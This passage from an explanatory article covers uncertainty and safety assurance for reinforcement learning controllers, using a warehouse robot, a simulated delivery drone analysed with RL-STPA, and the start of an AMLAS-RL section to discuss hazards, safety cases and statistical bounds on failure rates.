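# State-action uncertainty in the safety assurance of reinforcement learning agents

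## States, actions and safety evidence for a learned controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the controller to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, list the control of robotic hands, stratospheric balloons and blood glucose among its applications.

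Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of showing that a system's risk of harm, usually the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, is low enough for a given use. This is hard for a controller trained by reinforcement learning because it outputs an action in every state, whether or not anything similar came up in training, and the output doesn't indicate which is the case. Haider and colleagues describe such systems as failing silently. Anyone trying to show that the controller is safe must therefore address conditions in which nobody has observed it act.

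### A robot in a corridor

The standard mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. Suppose a robot carries boxes down a warehouse corridor to a loading bay, and people sometimes cross the corridor. Ten times a second, the robot speeds up, holds its speed or brakes. The state, s, is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings, including the robot's position and speed, its distance to the nearest person and how slippery the floor is. The action, a, is one of the three commands. A transition probability P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that state s′ comes next after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) scores the step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. A full specification also includes the distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps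 away is multiplied by γᵏ.

The policy, π, is the learned rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. Many training algorithms use the action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In an invented example, the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bay and −100 for hitting a person. Someone is standing in the corridor, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they fail to step aside if the robot speeds up. The action value of speeding up is therefore 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05. Braking delays the robot's arrival, and discounting cuts the reward to 0.9. This is still the higher value, so a policy that picks the action with the highest value brakes.

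All of this assumes that the state is known. A real robot gets an observation, o, from its rangefinder and wheel counter, which measure the state imperfectly. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that such limits make the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. This adds a probability O(o | s) of each observation in each state. An ideal controller would keep a belief, meaning a probability for every state it might be in. After each action, it would use P to predict the probability of each next state, then weight each state by how likely it was to produce the new observation. Many learned policies keep no explicit belief and map the last few observations directly to an action.

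### Where the doubt comes from

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing assurance method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. It lists "state-action uncertainty" among the challenges specific to reinforcement learning, along with interpreting rewards and transferring from simulation to reality, but does not define the term. A working definition is doubt about which state the system is in, which action the policy will choose and carry out in that state, and what will follow from that state and action.

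Uncertainty about the state starts with sensor error. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than sixty simulated tasks, models this error as a function that alters the true state, through noise or delay, before the policy receives it. If a rangefinder reads three metres when the true distance is two, the policy may choose the action that would be right at three metres.

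Other doubt remains when every sensor works perfectly, because some variables have no sensor. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of Atari games with controlled kinds of randomness, split the variance of the next state, given an observation and an action, as follows:

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var[E(s′ | s, a)]

The outer E and Var are taken over the states that could have produced the observation o. The expected variance measures true randomness in the surroundings, while the variance of the expectations measures the uncertainty from confusing states that look alike. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on one mission in twenty and the robot cannot detect this. It stops in 0.5 metres on a dry floor and 1.5 metres on a wet one, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on either. True randomness then contributes 0.01 square metres to the variance of the stopping distance,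 and confusion between wet and dry contributes 0.0475, or about 83 per cent of the total. A moisture sensor would remove that 83 per cent, which further training with the same sensors could not do.

A hidden variable matters only when the right action depends on it. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and clock in the game Boxing, the learning system DreamerV3 did no worse, averaging 86.9 points compared with 84.2 when both were visible.

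Other states never appear in training at all. A robot that encountered only people on foot during training may later meet a forklift truck. It will still output some action, and may well brake safely. Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision.

The simplest case of action uncertainty is a randomised policy. If it assigns 98 per cent to braking and 2 per cent to holding speed, the robot will occasionally fail to brake in a state where it nearly always does. Wrongly estimated action values do more damage because they make the bad action the preferred one. In the example of the person in the corridor, if training included too few such encounters, the policy's estimates might imply a collision chance of one in 2,000 when the true chance is one in twenty. The estimated value of speeding up would then be 0.9995 − 0.05, or about 0.95,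 which is higher than the 0.9 for braking, so the robot would speed up. Such errors occur in rarely trained states because action values converge on the true ones only with enough training, and in untrained states they can be almost anything, as Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*.

An action can be hard to predict without being wrong, though. The robot may be able to pass a pallet equally well on the left or the right, in which case the side it takes is hard to predict but doesn't affect safety. Eilers and colleagues treat this as a problem for ensembles, which are groups of separately trained policies whose disagreement serves as a warning signal, because the policies will also disagree wherever several actions are equally good.

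Uncertainty also arises when the machine carries out the action. Barsainyan and colleagues write C(ã | a) for the probability that the system executes ã when the policy chose a. Execution can also be delayed. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a hazard analysis method for learned policies, includes response lags of up to five time steps among the faults to test. For the corridor robot, five steps is half a second, so at 1.5 metres per second it would travel 75 centimetres before it began to brake. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) uses a narrower term, "decision uncertainty", for inconsistency in a drone's control signals, measured without examining the controller's internals.

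The right action in a correctly perceived state can still turn out badly if the dynamics have changed. Eilers and colleagues define distributional shift as a difference in P(s′ | s, a) between training and use. Under partial observation, the observation model O(o | s) can shift as well. A heavier load changes how far the robot rolls after it brakes, whereas dirt on the rangefinder changes only what the robot senses. Either change makes the robot's situation out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data or dynamics of its training.

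Researchers usually divide all these sources of uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training experience, as with the forklift truck and the underestimated collision chance, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as whether a person steps aside, and more data cannot remove it. Hidden variables do not fit well into either kind. The wet floor looks random to the robot, and more missions of the same kind will not change that, but a cheap sensor would detect it. For safety purposes, it is often more useful to ask what would remove a given uncertainty (more training, a better sensor, a better brake, or nothing) than which kind it is.

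How much these disturbances reduce performance depends on the task. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the state or the action of a simulated two-legged runner. The performance of standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the noise appeared only after training. In *STORI*, random events that no action could influence cut scores in the game Breakout to 15 per cent of the baseline. Scores in Boxing fell much less. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute this partly to the player's chance to retreat and reposition, whereas a single wrong move in Breakout loses the ball. These results are game scores and simulated rewards, so they measure harm only by analogy. But the contrast also applies to machines, where two equally uncertain controllers pose different safety problems if only one has room to recover.

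### Hazards, safety cases and a network without parts

A hazard is a system condition that can lead to harm, and a loss is the harm. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) illustrates the difference with a gas canister, where the hazard is the high pressure inside and the accident is the violent rupture. For the corridor robot, one hazard is being closer to a person than its stopping distance, and the corresponding loss is an injury to that person.

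Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such conditions and for how a system could get into them. Senczyszyn and colleagues adopt three tests for a well-stated hazard from the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. The hazard must be a condition of the system as a whole, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent. "The floor is wet" fails because it describes the environment, and "the rangefinder is broken" fails because it describes a cause inside a component. "The robot is moving" also fails because the robot has to move to do its job.

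The results support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case defines that environment through an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the developers intend the controller to work and claim that it does so safely. For the robot, the envelope might specify indoor corridors, loads under 40 kilograms and speeds under 1.5 metres per second. Without an envelope, the safety case would need evidence covering every possible condition, which no one could provide.

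Two of the classic methods rely on dividing a system into components. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each component can fail to the consequences. Both suit a robot with separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, because each module has a stated job and its failure can be defined as not doing that job. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that a policy that maps observations directly to actions through a single neural network has no such divisions. Its millions of numerical parameters act together, and none of them has the job of spotting people. When the robot speeds up towards someone, the analyst may find that nothing has broken, since every parameter has the value that training gave it. The classic methods remain useful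 for the brake, the battery and the rangefinder, but they do not analyse how the policy turns a sensor reading into a command.

An alternative to analysing components is to label each state-action pair safe or unsafe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) formally defines an action as unsafe in a state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. This definition does not account for later steps. If unsafe states include only collisions, a fast robot two metres from a wall on a wet floor may have no unsafe action available and still be certain to crash. Designers can fix this by also counting as unsafe every state from which a crash is unavoidable, but they then have to work out which states those are. Imrie and colleagues doubt that people can say what is safe pair by pair, because training was supposed to discover the relation between states and actions. They recommend judging sequences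 of steps instead.

### Assurance built for predictable systems

Bragg and Habli, of MBDA and the University of York, argued more broadly in 2018 that established assurance methods do not fit reinforcement learning. They observed that most safety standards assume a predictable system, one that gives the same output whenever its inputs and starting state are the same. Engineers predict how such a system will interact with its surroundings, set constraints based on those predictions, and offer fault trees and similar analyses as evidence. The safety case holds as long as the predictions do. A system that learns changes its behaviour with experience, so it may choose differently tomorrow than it does today. Designers cannot foresee all its failure modes, and constraints fixed at design time cannot assure its safety throughout its life.

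The proposed safety argument replaces the old one and follows the system as it changes. At any moment, the system should be in a safe configuration, moving safely to a new one, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Much of the support for this argument has to come from monitoring during operation. The evidence for each of these claims is left to later work, so the proposal is only an outline of a safety case.

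Part of the 2018 argument assumes that learning continues after deployment, but many developers choose not to allow this. Haider and colleagues, for example, assume that training ends and the policy's parameters are frozen before the controller goes into service. A frozen policy that always takes its highest-valued action gives the same command whenever it receives the same observation, so that part of the argument no longer applies. An engineer can replay any observation to see what the policy does, but still cannot say in advance what it will do for the vast number of observations that nobody has tried. The surroundings also keep changing after the policy is frozen, so a prediction on which the safety case rests can fail without any further learning.

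### What a safety claim can promise

Eilers and colleagues divide the doubts that an assurance argument must address into specification, technical and assurance uncertainty. Specification uncertainty concerns what counts as safe behaviour in a complex environment, such as how close a robot may come to a person and whether that distance changes if the person is walking towards it. Technical uncertainty concerns whether the controller will behave safely under all its operating conditions, and includes most state-action uncertainty. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the evidence justifies confidence that the safety goals are met. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* makes the same division and traces all three kinds to the complexity of the task, the environment, the data and the model.

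The division is useful because each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. More test missions reduce assurance uncertainty but do not change the robot. Retraining may reduce technical uncertainty, but it produces a new policy, to which the old test results no longer strictly apply. Neither testing nor retraining corrects a badly chosen minimum distance.

Safety claims also differ in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sets out three levels, which the corridor robot can illustrate. Let the cost of a time step be 1 if the robot is closer to a person than its stopping distance, and 0 otherwise.

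| Level | Claim | For the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| I | Expected total cost stays below a limit | On average, at most one step per mission is too close |
| II | The constraint holds with a stated probability at each step | At every step, the chance of being too close is at most 0.1% |
| III | The constraint always holds | The robot is never too close |

Level I covers methods that encourage safety without guaranteeing it, such as adding a penalty to the reward or limiting expected cost. A limit on expected cost can hide a long violation in a single mission because it applies to an average. If a fleet's robots complete 99 missions without a fault and then spend ten seconds of the hundredth too close to somebody, the average is exactly one bad step per mission, which meets the limit. Level III allows no violations, but with random disturbances it generally depends on further assumptions.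 *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that a constraint on the state cannot in general hold with probability one without a further condition, such as a bound on the size of the disturbances. A safety case that claims a constraint always holds is therefore only as good as its assumption about the hardest push or the most slippery floor. In 2024 Haider and colleagues judged that most reinforcement learning methods worked at Level I, that stronger guarantees were available only in problems with few dimensions, and that researchers tested almost exclusively in the training environment.

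### From single decisions to whole missions

A Level II claim, as Brunke and colleagues state it, applies to each time step, but people care about whole missions, over which small risks can add up. Suppose the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of a bad action at each decision and a 50-second mission takes 500 decisions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad action during the mission is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

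Errors are not independent, however. The same network makes every decision, and a tenth of a second later the robot is in nearly the same state, so whatever caused one error is likely to cause another. Sensor faults can also persist, as when a rangefinder stays dirty until someone cleans it. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues let disturbances act at every step, every episode or varying intervals. Errors are also more common in difficult places. In tests by Imrie and colleagues, a simulated delivery vehicle spent about 50% more time in unsafe zones when it started close to an obstacle.

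Dependence between errors can greatly change the chance of at least one bad action in a mission. With the average held at 0.1 per cent per decision, that chance could be as low as 0.1 per cent, if the decisions in each mission were either all wrong or all right, or as high as 50 per cent, if no mission ever had more than one error. The average is also 0.1 per cent if the robot never errs on a dry floor, errs on 2 per cent of its decisions on a wet one, and has a wet floor in one mission in twenty. Only about 5 per cent of missions then contain a bad action, compared with 39 per cent if errors were independent, but these include practically every mission on a wet floor, with ten bad actions each on average.

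It is therefore safer to count failures by mission and to choose test missions independently of one another. Suppose n missions produce k failures, and each mission has the same unknown failure probability p. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of p compatible with that result. For a 95 per cent interval, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit is the value at which the chance of k or more is 2.5 per cent. The interval is called "exact" because it is calculated from binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are rare. Five failures in 100 missions give an interval from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Reporting only the observed rate of 5 per cent would hide how much higher the robot's true failure probability might be. In the experiments in *Can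 you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that single estimates of common machine-learning measures tend to overstate performance.

When no mission fails, the lower limit is zero, so the whole 5 per cent can go to the upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 missions without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean missions, and below one in a million about three million. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The 95 per cent means that if many teams tested many robots this way, at most one team in twenty would state a bound below the true rate, not that this particular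 robot has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

The bound also applies only under the conditions of the test, so missions in a simulator bound the failure rate only in that simulator. If the developers find a failure and retrain the policy, the earlier successes are evidence about a different policy. A bound on the average failure rate across the operating envelope also gives little information about the rate under any one condition. Among 300 missions chosen at random, about 15 would encounter a wet floor. If all 300 succeeded, the bound would be 1 per cent for the whole envelope but about 18 per cent for wet floors, because only those 15 missions tested them. Reducing the wet-floor bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 missions on wet floors without a failure.

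## A delivery drone and the search for unsafe actions

A test campaign can bound a failure rate only under the conditions that engineers thought to test. They use hazard analysis to find those conditions in advance, and one of the main methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) lists aerospace, defence and nuclear power among the industries that use it. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component is working. This makes it a natural candidate for analysing a learned policy, which may cause an accident even though nothing is broken.

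### The four steps of STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, which can include a failed mission as well as an injury. Analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss and turn every hazard into a constraint, so that "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". A hazard doesn't have to end in a loss. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas away from the nearest town, because the plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind.

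The second step produces the control structure, a diagram showing every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Controllers may be computers or people. Each has a control algorithm (its rule for choosing commands) and a process model (its internal picture of what it controls). A running example in the handbook is an aircraft's automatic brake controller, which must brake after landing and must not brake during a normal take-off.

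In the third step, the analysts go through the commands one at a time and look for situations in which each would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in that situation, including the right command with the wrong strength or direction.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or out of order.
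- It stops a continuous command too soon or keeps it up too long.

Each result is an unsafe control action, and its description must include the situation that makes it unsafe. For example, "the controller brakes" is incomplete without "during a normal take-off". The description must also give the actual situation rather than what the controller believes. "The controller brakes when it has mistaken take-off for landing" includes the cause of the action, but causes are addressed in the fourth step.

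Analysts write loss scenarios to explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. Suppose an aircraft lands but does not slow down. The wheel-speed signal may have briefly dropped to zero while the anti-skid system was working, so the process model showed the aircraft as already stopped. The software may have taken too long to compute the command. The controller may have sent the command on time to a brake that responded slowly, or the brakes may have worked while the wheels slid on a wet runway. These explanations correspond to the parts of state-action uncertainty: the state, the choice of action, its execution and its result.

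Doing this analysis by hand takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Considering four types of unsafe control action for each gives 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four types of loss scenario for each of those gives 320 loss scenarios.

### What changes for a learned policy

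To write a loss scenario, the analyst has to know something about how the controller decides. A brake controller has a written rule and a variable that records whether the aircraft has landed, but a policy network has neither in readable form. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that applying STPA directly would mean examining every combination of state and action at once, which is infeasible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Their method, RL-STPA, keeps the losses and hazards of ordinary STPA and replaces much of the rest with experiments.

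The analysts divide the mission into phases, which take the place of the control structure. They test each phase separately, but the policy still trains on the whole mission because training it on each phase separately could lose useful behaviour that spans several phases. They can identify the phases from the order of events, by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar, or by asking an expert. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the division currently relies heavily on the expert. Testing phases in isolation also leaves out the transitions between them. For example, a drone that finishes one phase flying fast and banking hard may begin the next in a state that no isolated test starts from.

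The analysts then use perturbation tests instead of reasoning about the control loop. They disturb the simulated conditions, repeat the phase and look for patterns in the runs that go wrong. Of the eight disturbances, three affect the sensors (random noise, a view up to half blocked, and a delay of up to five frames) and two affect the actuators (noise and lag). The other three are wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog and moving obstacles.

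The developers use the findings in two ways. They set operating limits based on where the policy has performed safely, and they change the training, for example by adding practice in the conditions that caused failures or increasing the penalty for the behaviour that led to them. The developers then retrain the policy and the analysts test it again, repeating the cycle until it meets the mission's safety criteria.

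RL-STPA also supports a different kind of conclusion from STPA. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and tell analysts not to argue over whether the best or the worst case is more likely. RL-STPA measures how often each failure occurs. This is useful, but someone must then decide what frequency is low enough, which in RL-STPA depends on the mission's objectives.

### The drone's hazards and unsafe actions

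Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadcopter that carries a package through a forest. They modelled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research drone. The simulated drone has a laser rangefinder (LiDAR), satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target.

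The losses are injury or death, damage to property, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. Three hazards can lead to these losses: the drone may come closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation, fail to reach its destination, or fail to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The first hazard leads to two constraints. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and, if it doesn't, the system must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. The second constraint is hard to meet at full speed, because a drone flying straight at a tree at 15 metres per second covers the last 0.25 metres in about 17 milliseconds.

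The mission has three phases: take-off and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern the second phase, for which the team identified four unsafe control actions.

| Type in STPA | Unsafe control action for the drone |
|---|---|
| Not given | The drone takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle |
| Given | It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle |
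| Wrong time | It takes avoiding action too late to clear the obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Its avoiding action is too weak to keep a safe distance |

The last entry is in the wrong place, because the handbook assigns commands that are too weak to the "given" type. The four types are prompts for the analyst, and one of them has gone unused here. A drone could start the right turn on time and then straighten up before passing the tree. The table contains no such case, so an analyst working from it might not look for one.

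"Avoiding action" is the analyst's name for a stretch of flight, and the network does not output it as a separate command. Senczyszyn and colleagues examined the flight paths to decide which unsafe action had occurred, and they attributed most failures to avoiding action of the wrong strength. But a weak turn and a late turn can leave much the same path, as can a turn that would have been right in still air if the wind then pushed the drone sideways. Each explanation would suggest a different repair. The researchers accept that they can find statistical links between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions.

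### Results by wind speed

The team trained the policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses two neural networks. The actor network chooses the actions, and the critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in one update. The team used a setting of 0.2, so an update gains nothing further from changing an action's probability by more than 20 per cent.

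In the obstacle-avoidance test, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree, with its target on the opposite side, and had to reach the same distance beyond the tree. The team reports 20 flights each for the baseline, a cluster of three trees and wind of 9 metres per second. The success rates at the other wind speeds are also multiples of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 flights. The intervals below assume 20 flights per condition and use the exact binomial method.

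| Condition | Success rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 83–100% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 68–99% |

Strong wind clearly makes the policy worse. If it made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 20 successes in calm air and 11 at 9 metres per second would appear about once in 800 comparisons. Chance alone could explain the smaller differences, which are the one failure at 4.5 metres per second, the two failures among three trees, and the fall from 55 to 40 per cent at the highest speed.

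### Whether 4.5 metres per second is a safe limit

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its baseline training, which include obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence for deriving this operating envelope from the test results is weak.

The most serious problem appears with no wind. The drone got past the tree on every baseline flight, which counted as success, but it broke the 0.25-metre separation rule. That breach was the first of the three hazards, and it is a hazard even without a crash, just as the gas release is a hazard even when the wind blows it away from the town. By the standard the team set at the start, the policy failed in the easiest condition. The separation rule exists because a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a trunk on a calm day has little room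 for anything else to go wrong.

The published results give only success rates and the statement that violations occurred, so they do not show how close the drone came to the obstacle. The team devised a penalty that would have shown this, equal to −5 × (0.25 − d)/0.25, where d is the measured distance to the obstacle in metres. A drone 20 centimetres from a tree would score −1, and one touching it would score −5. Because the penalty uses the distance measured by the LiDAR, the safety score in a test with a faulty LiDAR would contain the same error as the policy's input. A simulator should therefore score the true distance instead.

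The number of flights is also too small. Twenty successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate of about 83 per cent, which would still produce 20 clean flights about one time in forty. The drone failed once in 20 flights at the proposed limit of 4.5 metres per second, so the true rate there could be as low as 75 per cent. Even the observed 95 per cent would be poor for this mission because the drone must pass more than one tree. If it gets past each tree 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, it gets past ten trees about 60 per cent of the time.

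The 20 flights may also have been very similar. They all began at the same distance from the tree, so they give little evidence about other angles and speeds of approach. The reported tests don't combine wind with the cluster of trees, and there are no results for take-off or landing. One limit also requires that obstacles not vary in size, which excludes any real forest.

The team could derive the limit more soundly by choosing the required success rate before testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of passes succeed at a given wind speed, it would need 59 flights without a failure, or 93 with one. A pass would count as a success only if the drone kept its distance. The team would test the wind speeds in ascending order and stop at the first one that did not qualify, so that it could not try many limits and keep one that passed by luck. With 20 flights per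 speed, no speed could qualify, not even calm air, even if every flight succeeded. The team would also need more test points between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, because the success rate fell by 40 percentage points somewhere in that range.

Somebody then has to keep the drone within the wind limit. None of its three sensors measures wind directly, so the decision not to fly would have to be based on a weather station, a forecast or an estimate of how far the drone is drifting. An ordinary STPA control structure could have exposed this gap, because analysts would have assigned the wind limit to a controller, perhaps the operator who launches the drone, and checked what feedback that controller receives about the wind. RL-STPA loses this check because it replaces the control structure with mission phases.

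### Faults in combination

The drone results cover wind and the arrangement of trees. The method also includes noisy or delayed sensors, slow actuators, fog and moving obstacles, but the team reports no results for them. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from tests of a drone's landing under environmental and sensor disturbances. Failure rates rose by up to 60 per cent when training had not prepared the policies for combined disturbances.

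Faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A sensor delay of five frames may do little harm while the drone holds a steady course in calm air, but in a gust the same delay makes the drone correct for a position it has already left.

RL-STPA explores its disturbances with a grid search, which tries each one at set levels, but a complete grid soon becomes too large. Eight disturbances at five levels each give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and flying each combination 20 times would require about 7.8 million flights. At one second of computing per flight, that would take about 90 days on a single processor. Those flights would cover one phase of the mission with one arrangement of trees, and a combination with 20 successful flights could still have a true success rate as low as 83 per cent. At 300 flights per combination, the total would be about 117 million.

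Changing one disturbance at a time needs only 33 conditions and 660 flights, but it cannot detect interactions. Testing every pair of disturbances at all five levels would take at most 14,000 flights. This is practical but would miss failures that require three disturbances at once. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computing required and warn that perturbation tests may miss rare cases and cannot guarantee that analysts have found every loss scenario. One of their proposals for future work is to replace the grid with methods that concentrate on high-risk regions.

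Other researchers already have such methods. *Gimitest* (2026) describes search-based testing, in which an algorithm runs the policy, scores what happens and uses the score to choose the next test, so that the search moves towards situations where the policy fails. Adaptive stress testing, an early form, began with aircraft collision-avoidance systems, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). This method treats the choice of disturbances as a separate Markov decision process, in which the tester looks for a sequence that ends in failure.

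Many of these searches use the policy's reward as a guide. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained policy earns high reward almost everywhere, so the reward is little help in finding the remaining failures. Their method prioritises promising tests while keeping the tests varied, and it reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

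*DreamTest* (2026) instead trains a model to predict which configurations will make the policy fail, and searches for configurations the model rates as risky. It also identifies two ways to overstate the success of such a search. Failures recorded during training may come from an earlier, weaker version of the policy, and a search that starts from known failures may just find them again. Rerunning every configuration with the final policy and counting only new failures avoids both problems.

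This kind of search is good at finding loss scenarios, but it does not directly give a failure rate. Because it picks conditions that look dangerous, the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the drone will fail in service. If it finds no failures, they may be rare or the search may have been poor. An operating limit still needs flights under conditions drawn at random from the claimed envelope, or a statistical correction for how the search chose its conditions.

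### Retraining with wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from the drone's poor results in wind that its training had included too little wind. They added training stages of three million time steps at each wind level, from weakest to strongest, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to later work.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025 (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), had already reported that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. If each figure comes from 20 flights, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred comparisons, so the retraining very probably helped. But the training now included the wind used in the test, and the drone may be no better prepared for a disturbance that the analysts have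 not thought of. Retraining also produces a new policy, and the slides do not include new calm-air or three-tree tests to show that the drone still does as well in those conditions.

The slides and the 2026 paper also disagree in two places. In the slides, the 55 per cent success rate is for "heavy wind", but in the paper it is for medium wind of 9 metres per second, and the rate in heavy wind of 18 metres per second is 40 per cent. It is therefore unclear how strong a wind the retrained drone can cope with. The drone maintained its minimum separation in the baseline according to the slides, but not according to the paper. The two accounts may describe different flights or different versions of the policy. Until the team explains the difference, a safety case should rely on the less favourable account, particularly as the team then changed the reward to correct the drone's failure to maintain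 separation.

### Other uses of STPA for learned systems

Other analysts have applied STPA to learned controllers and kept the control structure. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis that preceded a July 2023 flight test of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft flown by agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts followed the handbook's steps in two analyses, meeting every two weeks from February to August 2023. One of the analyses examined a reinforcement learning algorithm that doses insulin in an artificial pancreas.

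These cases weaken the argument against including a policy network in a control structure. Ordinary STPA already includes human controllers, whose internal workings the analyst cannot inspect. A pilot appears in the diagram as a single box with commands going out and feedback coming in, and a policy can appear in the same way. The analyst can then examine the operator, the launch decision and the sensors around the policy, but cannot explain the policy's choices by reading its control algorithm. Perturbation tests can add the most here, and the drone's unenforced wind limit is a reason to use them together with STPA.

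Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learned systems and found that most considered only the system in operation. In their summary table, just two papers also model its development. Their own version, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure in two further directions. It adds the developers as controllers, so an incomplete reward function or a badly chosen training setting becomes an unsafe control action. Leaving wind out of the drone's training would be one such action. DeepSTPA also models the network layer by layer. For an emergency-braking system that learns action values, they list a gap between the estimated and the true highest value as an unsafe control action.

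Under the handbook's rules, that gap is a cause, not an action, and it isn't tied to a situation. The remedies are general good practice, such as balancing exploration against using what the policy already knows. From their own comparison of the two analyses, Qi and colleagues judge DeepSTPA to be more comprehensive than STPA but say it takes more time and effort. They did not test whether the braking system had the faults on their list, or whether the remedies would make it safer.

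Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024), in *STPA-RL*, reverse the roles and use reinforcement learning as a tool for STPA. They study the doors between a station platform and the track. The door can be in four positions, the train in three conditions, and an obstacle present or absent, which makes 24 states. With two commands, open and close, there are 48 state-action pairs. They trained an agent with rewards for safe commands, ran it for 1,000 episodes and recorded the path to every hazard. The most frequent hazard, with 38 per cent of the total, was a door left open when the train was ready to depart. That figure depends on how the simulator generates obstacles and on how often the agent still chose an unsafe command after training, so it does not estimate how often a real door would fail. An analyst could also check all 48 pairs by hand, but could not list every pair for the drone, because its positions,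 speeds and distances vary continuously.

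## A delivery vehicle tested against its safety requirements

A hazard analysis identifies what a learned controller must not do. A safety case also needs limits on how often or how long the controller may do it, tests that measure this, and an argument connecting the tests to the limits. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, sets out how to produce these. In July 2025 Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle.

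### A safety case in six stages

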